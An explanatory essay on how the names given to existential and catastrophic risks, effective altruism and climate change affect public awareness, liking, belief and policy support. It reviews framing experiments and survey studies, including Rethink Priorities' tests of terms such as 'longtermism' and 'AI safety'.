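# How names and branding affect the public reception of existential risk ideas

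## The ideas, the communities and the words used for them

In October 2025 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, renamed its artificial intelligence programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" ("transformative" meaning, roughly, able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did). Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had taken the old name to mean that the funder opposed AI, or technology in general. The funder also wanted room to support work on AI's benefits, and it liked the idea of saying what it was for. It said it would keep all its areas of work, rank proposals as before and still put most of the money towards preventing catastrophes.

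People who worry that some disaster could destroy humanity, or permanently cripple it, have often disagreed about whether to call the danger existential risk, extinction or global catastrophe, and about whether to call themselves effective altruists, rationalists, longtermists or nothing in particular. Their critics have added other names. The underlying question is which of an audience's reactions change with the word used and which stay the same. For years, people debating this had little to go on but their own impressions. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs surveys for charities and their funders, began testing the terms, it remarked that the debate had gone on almost entirely without data, although the questions are largely empirical. Some measurements now exist, along with anecdotes and a good deal of guesswork.

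### The ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. Endurable risks include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include a fatal car crash (personal) and a genocide (local). Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't depend on probability, so a very unlikely risk can still be existential.

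The clause about potential excludes some horrors. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. The clause also covers some futures in which people live on, such as one where human development stops for good at a level far below what it might have reached. Whether a future qualifies depends on what humanity could have become, and people will disagree about that. American law avoids the problem by dropping the clause. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), under an act of 2022, defines "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction.

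Global catastrophic risk is the broader term, covering very great harm on a worldwide scale whether or not humanity could recover. In their edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count past wars and plagues as examples. The term has no exact threshold, but the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, said an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or caused $10 billion in damage would not qualify. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while extinction would be both.

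Longtermism is the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key priority for people alive today. The case for it is that future people matter, there could be an enormous number of them, and what people do now can predictably affect how their lives go. A stronger version holds that improving the long-term future is *the* key priority. Longtermists usually care about existential risk, but a longtermist might prefer to work on political institutions. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century also has reason enough to prevent it for the sake of people already alive, without being a longtermist.

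AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from a loss of human control. The technical research that Open Philanthropy funds under this heading aims to make advanced systems more trustworthy, robust, controllable and "aligned" (pursuing the goals their makers intend). Open Philanthropy lists work on policy and regulation separately, as AI governance. AI safety also covers many problems that do not threaten human survival, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

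### The communities

Two overlapping communities have done much to spread these ideas. One is the rationalist community, which grew around the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, and the forum LessWrong. In a 2016 talk on the history of effective altruism, given with his fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, Toby Ord dated the blog to 2006 and the forum to 2009. Members of the community wanted to form more accurate beliefs and get better at achieving their aims, whatever those were. Risks from AI were a central topic from early on. Yudkowsky had already co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies these risks. The Center for Applied Rationality later began teaching the community's methods of reasoning in workshops.

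Effective altruism began with charity. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes it as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. GiveWell, which searches for the most cost-effective charities, started in 2007. Giving What We Can followed in 2009 with 23 founding members, who had pledged a tenth of their income. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers, started in 2011. At the end of that year, the Centre for Effective Altruism became the umbrella for several such groups, and its founders chose the movement's name by vote. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. For 2016 alone, MacAskill credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria, sparing 360 million hens from cages and helping to make technical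 AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. An outsider who has heard of only one of these efforts will have a skewed picture of the movement.

The communities share people and topics. Ord recalled that the LessWrong circle was already discussing existential risk when he introduced its members to GiveWell. When the Centre for Effective Altruism sought support for an official definition, the endorsers included Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld. But a person can donate to buy bed nets without having an opinion about AI, or care about sound reasoning without being committed to altruism. The vocabulary has also changed, as when Open Philanthropy renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

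### Names, brands, frames and source cues

People who argue about "branding" tend to conflate several things, one of which is the name itself. Rethink Priorities isolated the name in one of its pilot studies by showing respondents the same description of a field under different headings. The description was of a field that tries to reduce the risk of pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technologies. Some respondents saw it under the heading "Existential Risk Reduction" and others under "Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction".

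A brand is what an audience associates with a name, whatever the name literally means. The literal meaning of "effective altruism" has not changed since 2021, but since then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's best-known promoters, has collapsed in a fraud scandal. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Among the few who could explain effective altruism clearly, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is consistent with FTX having damaged the brand, though people who have heard of FTX probably differ in other ways from people who have not.

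A frame is the way a message presents its subject, and it can change while the name stays the same. Some frames restate the same facts in logically equivalent words, and others stress one true aspect over another. Giving What We Can tried presenting the same 10 per cent pledge as an obligation and as an opportunity. MacAskill reports that the "opportunity" version worked much better, though he calls this anecdotal.

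A source cue is information about who is speaking or who agrees. An American who learns that legislators of both parties voted for an infrastructure law may well think better of the law without learning anything about the roads and bridges in it.

In real speech, a name can also carry a frame and a clue to the speaker's politics. *TIME*'s *Why 'Global Warming' Is Scarier Than 'Climate Change'* gives the example of "estate tax" and "death tax", two American names for the same tax on what the dead leave behind. "Death tax" makes dying sound like the taxable act, and because opponents of the tax are the ones who use the phrase, it also hints at the speaker's politics. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* draws a similar distinction between "labelling effects", which come from the term, and "framing effects", which come from tailoring the information around it. That distinction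 helps in sorting studies, but an experiment that swaps one loaded name for another can't by itself show whether the word, its frame or its political signal made the difference.

### Five kinds of reception

The claim that a name "works" is just as vague, because an audience can respond in several ways. Awareness is whether people have heard of a thing, and liking is how warmly or coldly they feel towards it. Belief is whether they accept the claims that go with it, for instance that AI could cause human extinction. Policy support is whether they back or oppose laws and spending, and action is what they do themselves, such as donating, voting or changing jobs.

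Self-reports are an unreliable measure of how many people have heard of effective altruism. In the 2025 survey, 12 per cent of American adults said they had heard of it, but 8 per cent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a name Rethink Priorities had made up to catch people who tick anything plausible. When respondents had to explain effective altruism in their own words, the estimate dropped to between 1 and 2 per cent on a generous reading of their answers, and lower still on a strict one. Though few people knew of the idea, it was fairly popular once explained. Among people who had not heard of the movement, 57 per cent reacted positively to a short description and only 7 per cent negatively.

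People can also believe that a problem is serious without supporting more action on it. The questionnaire in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* has separate items on how strongly respondents believe that climate change is a crisis, how worried they are about it, and whether society should do more or less about it. A respondent could consistently answer "a crisis", "very worried" and "the same amount" if they think that current efforts are adequate or that governments would waste the money.

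A change of name can therefore affect one measure and barely affect another, which is roughly what happened in a large American test. In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke, Sinatra and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms. Participants found "climate change" and "global warming" the most familiar and concerning and "climate justice" the least, with "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in between. Support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat varied less between terms, though "climate justice" again came last. An advocate who looked only at concern would have overestimated how much the choice of words could affect support for policy. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) bases the finding in its title on two experiments with 6,132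 people, the first spread over 63 countries.

The measures do sometimes move together. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Climate justice is unfamiliar in hard hit neighborhoods* reports that "climate justice" drew less concern, less urgency and less willingness to act than the other terms, and that its unfamiliarity accounted for the poor ratings. All of these studies record only what people say they are willing to do, such as eat less beef, which is easier than doing it.

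### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment uses two or more versions of a questionnaire that differ only in the thing being studied. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one version and compare the answers.

Assigning the versions at random makes it possible to conclude that the wording caused a difference in answers. If somebody instead compared readers of a newspaper that prints "climate emergency" with readers of one that prints "climate change", the first group might be more worried, but they might have been more worried before they read the paper. When chance decides who sees which version, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. If the answers then differ by more than luck would produce, the difference can be attributed to the wording. The FTX comparison and the story about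 the 10 per cent pledge both lack this protection. Nobody was assigned at random to know about FTX, and those who heard the "opportunity" pitch may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

Random assignment does not make the respondents typical of the country. To get a typical sample, pollsters use quotas and weighting, which counts answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. A study can do random assignment well and still have an unrepresentative sample, or the reverse.

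Researchers can also choose between showing each respondent one version, as in the test of the five climate terms (a between-subjects design), and having each respondent rate every item (a within-subjects design). The second is cheaper because it needs fewer respondents. Suppose Ann, a generous rater, gives one name a 6 out of 7 and another a 5, while Ben, a harsher rater, gives the same two names a 3 and a 2. Both prefer the first name by one point, and the results show this if each of them rates both names. If Ann sees only the second name and Ben only the first, the second name scores 5 and the first scores 3, so the less popular name appears to have won. With hundreds of people in each group, these differences between raters average out, but recruiting that many people costs more.

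The drawback is that people who see a whole list compare the names, so one that would have seemed fine alone can look weak beside a better one. Outside a survey, most people meet these names one at a time. A study can combine both approaches. In one pilot, Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which saw names only, descriptions only, or names with descriptions, and each person rated several items. In another, about 1,400 adults rated eight causes after reading one of two randomly assigned descriptions of each. Pandemic preparedness did about equally well whether it was described as strengthening health systems or as protection against a disease that "could threaten the destruction of humanity".

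Average ratings can be hard to interpret even when the design is sound. In a British study by the same team, respondents rated "AI safety" 6.00 on a seven-point scale and "effective giving" 5.65. The researchers estimated that a person would rate "AI safety" above "effective giving" about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. This is a real but mild preference, and it came from people who could see the whole list. The researchers warned that such a design is poorly suited to estimating how many people a name would attract on its own. For later work, they proposed showing each person a single realistic advertisement for effective altruism and measuring interest in signing up for a mailing list.

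## How wording changes people's judgments of risk

In the most famous experiment on wording, described in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it, and each student saw only one version of the question. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

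| Wording | Option | Outcome | Expected survivors | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A | 200 people will be saved | 200 | 72% |
| Lives saved | B | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 × 600 = 200 | 28% |
| Deaths | C | 400 people will die | 600 − 400 = 200 | 22% |
| Deaths | D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 1/3 × 600 = 200 | 78% |

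Options A and C describe the same programme, as do B and D. A person can rationally prefer either a certain result or a gamble, but the share of students who chose the certain result fell from 72 to 22 per cent when the wording changed. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

### The same facts in equivalent words

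Psychologists call this kind of rewording equivalence framing. Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost makes slightly less difference to them than the one before.

A rough calculation shows how this can reverse a choice. Suppose that saving *x* lives feels worth *x* to the power of 0.88, an exponent that the two psychologists estimated in 1992 from choices about money. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106 units. Saving 600 is worth about 278, so a one-third chance of it is worth about 93, and the certain option wins. With losses, 400 certain deaths feel as bad as about 195 units, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths comes to about 186. Now the gamble looks less bad. (The full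 theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sum leaves out.)

Tversky and Kahneman also mention an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein that is closer to the problem of preventing disasters. The study described an imaginary vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People found the vaccine more attractive when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases. The benefit was the same, but the description of full protection let people feel that they had eliminated one of the risks.

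The two versions of the disease problem may not be equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will live. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 18 combinations of descriptions that differed in how much they spelled out. Gaps and mismatches in the descriptions accounted for part of the framing effect. Some of it remained when people read complete descriptions, but only 97 participants had done so. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who resembled the US population, and the effect persisted among the 477 who saw complete descriptions. An advocate therefore can't assume that giving people all the numbers will cancel out the effect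 of the wording.

### How large the effect is

Replications usually find a smaller effect than the original. Researchers in the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the disease problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples. The effect was 0.60 in Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 1981 percentages work out at about 1.2, twice as large. Across more than 40 experiments modelled on the disease problem, 63 per cent of people chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 41 per cent when it was described in terms of deaths, which is still a large gap for a change of wording.

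*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the framing effect would persist when many people were already thinking about disease. It analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, recruited through social media between March and May 2020. The effect size was 0.69, a little larger than in Many Labs, and the effect was slightly stronger among people who were more concerned about the coronavirus.

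Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, got a different result from 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. He asked them to imagine running their state's pandemic policy and deciding how to loosen restrictions, with up to 600 deaths a week at stake. The gap between the "saved" and "deaths" versions was only about 5 points, small enough to be chance. However, Gaines compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, so his study is weak evidence that framing matters less when the danger is real. In his own sample, people who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19 showed a gap of about 20 points, compared with 6 among those who did not. The first group was too small for the difference to mean much, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if real danger made people immune to wording.

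A sizeable effect on a hypothetical choice need not change behaviour. Rachev and colleagues also asked people whether they had done everything they could to limit the spread of the virus, and found no link between the answers and the framing effect. This is only indirect evidence, because the study did not reword the health advice itself. More direct tests have compared messages about the benefits of doing something, such as going for a screening, with messages about the harms of not doing it. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found an average difference in persuasiveness of around 0.10. In 25 pooled studies of food, describing a product in positive terms improved people's attitudes by 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05.

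### Stressing one truth rather than another

Most disputes about what to call a danger involve terms that are not logically equivalent but stress different true aspects of it. Researchers call this emphasis framing. For example, a politician can accurately describe payments to poor families as help for people in need or as a cost to taxpayers.

With emphasis framing, people may change their opinion just because they have taken a relevant consideration into account. A voter who supports the payments after hearing about need but has doubts after hearing about cost has not contradicted herself, because need and cost are different reasons and she may not have had both in mind. Similarly, a reader may care little about "global catastrophe" but more about "extinction" because she has noticed that only extinction would rule out any recovery. A changed opinion is harder to defend this way in the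 disease problem, because anyone who knows that 600 lives are at stake and that the programme will save exactly 200 can work out that 400 people will die.

Emphasis can still mislead people who hear only one side. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found that, overall, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic experiments where people heard competing frames, such as one party talking about need and the other about cost.

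It is hard to choose a slogan from survey results because most such surveys show people one message with no opposing reply. The measured effect of a wording may be real but shrink considerably once opponents offer their own description.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Climate change is the best-studied case of a danger with two common names. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his side to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". But *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) found that 9 of 12 conservative American think tanks had more web pages with "global warming", while 10 of 14 liberal ones had more with "climate change". The paper suggested that "global warming" is easier to discredit because it implies rising temperatures, so any cold spell can seem to refute it, whereas "climate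 change" is compatible with all unusual weather.

Schuldt and colleagues tested whether the wording affected belief by surveying 2,267 members of an American online panel in the spring of 2009. Half read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming", while the other half read that it may have been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they thought this had been happening.

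Overall, 74.0 per cent leaned towards believing in "climate change" and 67.7 per cent towards believing in "global warming". Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans, 60.2 per cent of whom believed in "climate change" and 44.0 per cent in "global warming". Belief among Democrats was almost the same for both terms (86.4 and 86.9 per cent), and the differences among Independents were small enough to be chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was therefore 42.9 points when the question used "global warming" and 26.2 points when it used "climate change".

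The two questions differed in what they asked as well as in the name they used, though the result is often described as an effect of the name alone. Somebody who thought that temperatures had fallen, or had gone up and down, could truthfully agree that they had been "changing" and deny that they had been "going up". Schuldt and colleagues accepted that the two terms have different technical meanings, but doubted that this explained the result, because the effect was no different among better educated people, who would be more likely to know the distinction. That is weaker evidence against an effect of the phrase "going up", which anyone can understand. Some of the 16-point difference among Republicans may therefore come from the change in the question rather than the change in name. The panel was also unrepresentative of the country, so the exact percentages may not apply to Americans in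 general.

Later results are mixed. The Center for Climate Change Communication (2014) ran a nationally representative experiment in January 2014 and found that "global warming" was associated with better understanding of the problem, more emotional engagement and more support for personal and national action than "climate change". Among Independents, it was also associated with greater certainty that the phenomenon was happening. The two studies partly measured different things, and a name can be both harder to believe and more alarming. But the result for Independents does not fit the idea that "climate change" is always the more believable term.

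Later studies have mostly not found the partisan pattern. In a study published in 2020 that used a similar question in the United States, Britain and Australia, the wording made no difference to belief, even among conservatives. In a telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries in August and September 2021, respondents were somewhat more likely to believe in "climate change" than in "global warming", but the wording barely affected how worried they were or whether they blamed human activity. Left-wing and right-wing respondents mostly reacted alike. The American result may have depended on how politicians and commentators had used the two terms for years, in which case it is weak evidence about names for a danger that no party has yet taken up. Or people may have firmer opinions about the climate than they had in 2009, and firm opinions are harder to change.

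### "Crisis" and "emergency"

In 2019 the *Guardian* told its writers to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" to "climate change", hoping to convey how serious the problem was. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested whether such terms affect readers. The researchers showed 2,333 people imitation Associated Press posts on Twitter, each with a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. The posts used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The researchers separately varied whether the news was about the damage done by climate change, action against it, or both.

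The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action or the belief that people could solve the problem together. However, *What moves the climate communications needle* (Axios, 2021) reports that "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. The subject of the story mattered more than the term, so an editor who wants to change how readers feel would do better to focus on which stories to run. According to the New Statesman (2021), posts about damage made people more afraid and less confident that anything could be done.

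Reading one short post is a weak test of a term that newspapers might use every day for ten years. Repetition could make "emergency" sound normal or make readers tired of it. The experiment can't show which would happen because it surveyed people in a single sitting.

The five-term American experiment by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also found no evidence that "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" made the problem seem more urgent than "climate change" or "global warming" did. Unfamiliarity was linked to a weaker response for the terms in general, not only for "climate justice". Bruine de Bruin told the USC Price School that it is "harder to feel concern about something you're not sure you've heard of". But the researchers didn't assign familiarity at random, and people who follow climate news may know more of the terms and also care more about the problem.

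The Psychologist notes that the team described the differences in willingness to act as "small at best", and that Republicans often didn't respond to the terms at all. The researchers who tested climate terms in 63 countries went further and called focusing on subtle wording changes a poor use of resources.

A few findings suggest that strong words can put some people off. Grist describes a 2020 Taiwanese study in which "climate crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook, though Feldman and Hart found no such effect among Americans. NAAEE's *Investigating the Best Term for Global Warming* summarizes, for environmental educators, an exploratory study in which "climate crisis" was the term most likely to provoke disbelief. Overall, there is decent evidence that stronger names have little effect on the average reader, and much weaker evidence that they do harm.

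### Do frightening messages backfire?

Many people who write about disasters believe that fear paralyses audiences. One critic of "crisis-only" messages told the New Statesman that they keep an issue in view but produce "panic and powerlessness". The best-known theory of this kind comes from the communication researcher Kim Witte, who proposed in 1992 that people's response to a threat depends on efficacy, the belief that they can do something about it. People who have this belief try to reduce the danger, while those who lack it try to reduce their fear instead, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

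Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the general claim in *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis. They pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, mostly from research on health and safety, and compared frightening messages with milder ones or with none. The frightening messages did better by an average of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked best when they also told people what they could do and when the action only had to be done once, such as going for a screening. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

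That is fairly strong evidence against a blanket rule that fear backfires, but it doesn't show that every frightening message is safe. Some people may react badly even when the average response is good. Witte's prediction is about people who feel helpless, and a study of ordinary health advice may include few of them. The typical fear appeal is about smoking or unsafe driving, dangers that people can reduce by changing their own behavior.

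With climate change, one person's actions make almost no difference to the outcome, so efficacy has to mean something broader. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, studied three beliefs that might lead people to take part in politics: that they are capable of taking part, that the political system will respond, and that the proposed measures would work. They gave a national sample news stories with different efficacy content. Stories that encouraged people about their own ability to take part raised that belief, and stories that portrayed the political system as unresponsive lowered confidence in it. Most other variations had little effect. People who scored higher on any of the three beliefs were more likely to say they would take political action on the climate. This last result is a correlation, and people who already intend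 to campaign may well feel more capable of it.

Describing the threat before the remedy seems sensible, but the evidence for that order is limited. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, covers eight randomised trials that measured emotional reactions to environmental messages about health. In one trial, university students responded with more hope than fear to a message about reducing climate change, especially when a message about its dangers to health had come first. Across the trials, results for hope were mixed, and too few studies measured fear, anger or worry to draw conclusions.

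*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including one meant to arouse negative emotions. That approach increased willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points. Participants could also do a tedious on-screen task to have real trees planted, but none of the eleven approaches got them to do more of it, and several led them to do less. Dinerstein sums up the contrast in his title, *On Climate Change, We'd Rather Share Doom and Gloom Than Plant Trees*. People can therefore disagree about whether fear "works", depending on whether they count shares or trees. But the cheerful approaches didn't increase tree planting either, so the failure can't be blamed on fear in particular.

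### Dangers that are new to people

Researchers have since tested messages about extinction from AI and terms such as "longtermism", but much of the advice that advocates share still comes from studies of disease and climate. How much of that advice applies to human extinction depends on what caused the wording effects in those studies.

Equivalence framing probably applies to extinction risks too, since wording shifts people's answers to the disease problem even though most of them have never had to choose between public health programmes. If the vaccine result also holds for larger dangers, which is an extrapolation, people should prefer a plan that "eliminates" the risk from asteroids to one that reduces the total risk of extinction by the same amount. Extinction differs from the disease in one important way, because it would also prevent future generations from existing. A one-third chance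 of saving everyone and a certainty of saving a third of humanity have the same expected number of survivors among people alive today, but only the second guarantees that there will be anyone afterwards. Somebody who cares about humanity's future therefore has a reason to prefer the certain option under both wordings.

It is less clear whether names matter more or less when a danger is new. Schuldt and colleagues suggested that Democrats were unmoved partly because they had settled opinions about the climate, which would imply that people without such opinions are easier to sway. But in the American experiment, people tended to be less concerned when a term was unfamiliar, so a new name might get a weak response simply because it is new. Both could be true, since a name could strongly influence people's first impression and still leave most of them indifferent.

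The advice to stick with familiar terms is also less helpful here, because a danger that most people have never discussed may have no established name. "Climate emergency" was an alternative to the already familiar "climate change". A phrase built from ordinary words, such as "human extinction", might have an advantage over a technical one, but the climate experiments did not test that.

Another difference is that people can compare claims about global warming with the weather outside, so a cold day gets used as an argument against them. Nobody can compare a warning of human extinction with a previous case. Daily experience won't seem to confirm or refute the warning, so the audience has to rely more on argument and on whether it trusts the speaker. The name may then matter mostly for what it suggests about the speaker.

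The findings on fear are perhaps the least safe to apply to existential risk. Someone frightened about cancer can book a screening, and someone frightened about the climate can at least vote for a party with a plan. But a person who has just heard for the first time that humanity might die out often doesn't know what she could do, or whether anybody else has a remedy. Almost none of the messages in the fear research put people in that position, so its reassuring average result may not apply until advocates can tell people what to ask for.

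## Names for the danger: existential risk, extinction, global catastrophic risk and longtermism

Choosing between "existential risk", "extinction risk", "global catastrophic risk" and "longtermism" is only partly a matter of marketing, because the terms also differ in meaning. Advocates often treat them as competing labels for one concern, but two imaginary disasters show the difference. In one, a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and then ends. In the other, a single government takes over the world, kills few people and keeps power for as long as humans exist.

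### Do the names mean the same thing?

The pandemic is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The tyranny is probably an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives, because it would permanently close off most of what people might have achieved. Toby Ord's 2020 definition, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, includes cases where the loss of potential is nearly complete and only a remote chance of recovery remains. Ord deliberately left the thresholds vague. Whether the tyranny is also a *global* catastrophe depends on what counts as harm. Taking away the freedom of eight billion people seems like a very great harm, but someone who measures harm only in deaths and dollars might not count it.

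The tyranny is also an awkward case in other ways. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes typical examples of existential catastrophe as relatively sudden events, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, whereas a world tyranny might arrive through decades of treaties and elections. Philosophers also disagree about what would make it existential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several possible definitions, including one based on the loss of expected value (the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, then added up) and another based on the loss of potential. Suppose the world government has one chance in a thousand of falling, after which humanity would flourish. Nearly all the expected value has been lost, but arguably not the potential, since the good future could still happen.

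Some of these terms can be swapped without changing the subject. "X-risk" is short for "existential risk", and "extinction risk" works equally well for an asteroid big enough to kill everyone. But replacing "existential" with "extinction" excludes tyranny, and replacing it with "global catastrophic" adds pandemics that humanity would survive. These differences can affect where money goes. A remote shelter for a few thousand people might do a lot to prevent extinction but save almost none of the victims of a plague, while better hospitals might save many of those victims but do little to prevent extinction. So when a funder such as Open Philanthropy replaces "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" in a team's name, applicants have reason to ask whether the team's work has changed too.

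"Longtermism" names a moral view rather than a danger, so an advocate who switches to it from "existential risk" changes the subject from what might happen to what matters.

Some people think "existential" and "extinction" risks differ less than they seem to. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that a civilisation permanently stuck on Earth would die out much sooner than one that spread through the universe, and that this early end accounts for most of what would be lost. On that view, many "permanent" setbacks amount to premature extinction. But the argument wouldn't apply to a tyranny that spread through space and lasted as long as a free civilisation would have.

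Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the field for defining existential risk by a very large loss of value rather than by extinction. They think this definition relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. (Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on total well-being, and transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings.) If they are right, someone who donates to reduce "existential risk" because she wants humanity to survive may be partly funding something else. The criticism seems strongest when the lost value consists of vast future populations in space. It is weaker in the case of tyranny, which many people with no interest in space would consider one of the worst things that could happen.

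### How much people like each name

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of these names and the ideas behind them. In its Manifund funding appeal, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, the team said it hoped to help people decide, for example, whether to talk about "longtermism" or just about "risks from AI". Respondents in all three studies used a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", with 4 as neutral.

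The test of eight causes, mentioned earlier, left out the names and compared a "moderate" description of each cause with a "controversial" one. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for farmed animals and for digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious), but there was no apparent gap for climate change or pandemics. The researchers suggested that COVID-19 had made it sound less alarmist to say that a pandemic could destroy humanity. They put AI in neither the large-gap group nor the no-gap group.

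So talk of humanity's end doesn't always put people off. But the study can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction", because the paired descriptions differed in several ways. For example, the moderate description of AI mentioned a remedy, while the controversial one mentioned a threat. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people might be reacting to the word "extinction", to a mention of campaigning or to a generally radical tone.

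In the study that separated names from descriptions, the 690 people who saw only names were told to judge them as names, whether or not they had heard of them. They liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" almost as much as "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low, did relatively poorly, and "longtermism" did particularly badly. People who read descriptions were more positive about nearly everything except longtermism. More respondents chose longtermism as their least preferred item than any other, and fewer chose it as their most preferred. Younger people liked it somewhat more than older people did, but still not much.

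Longtermism did badly even when people read its description without the name, so the name can't be the whole problem, although David Moss, who managed the research, suggested that an "-ism" may sound like an ideology. The description was abstract and placed the benefits "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". The description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. People were comparing a moral principle with an effort to prevent specific disasters, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the second.

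The remaining study compared broad ideas with specific causes. About 1,200 British adults rated seven items, each with a name and a description. AI safety (6.00), global catastrophic risk reduction (5.95) and pandemic preparedness scored highest. Effective altruism, effective giving and action on climate change were slightly behind, and longtermism was last at 4.75. Respondents showed no general preference for specific causes, since global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad idea, did about as well as AI safety. It came first when people said which topic they most wanted to learn about, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last again. Pandemic preparedness did relatively poorly on that question, perhaps because people felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

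### What a gap of 1.25 points means

The average for AI safety was 1.25 points higher than the average for longtermism, but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers varied. It would be enormous if nearly everybody had answered 5 or 6, and more modest if the answers had ranged widely from 1 to 7. The researchers therefore also reported the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a person will rate one item above another. The simplest way to calculate it is to add the number of people who rate the first item higher to half the number who rate the two equally, then divide by the total number of people. If six people in ten rate AI safety higher, two rate longtermism higher and two rate them equally, the probability of superiority is (6 + 1) / 10, or 70 per cent.

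In the British study, the researchers expected about 78 per cent of people to rate AI safety above longtermism, but only about 51 per cent to rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction.

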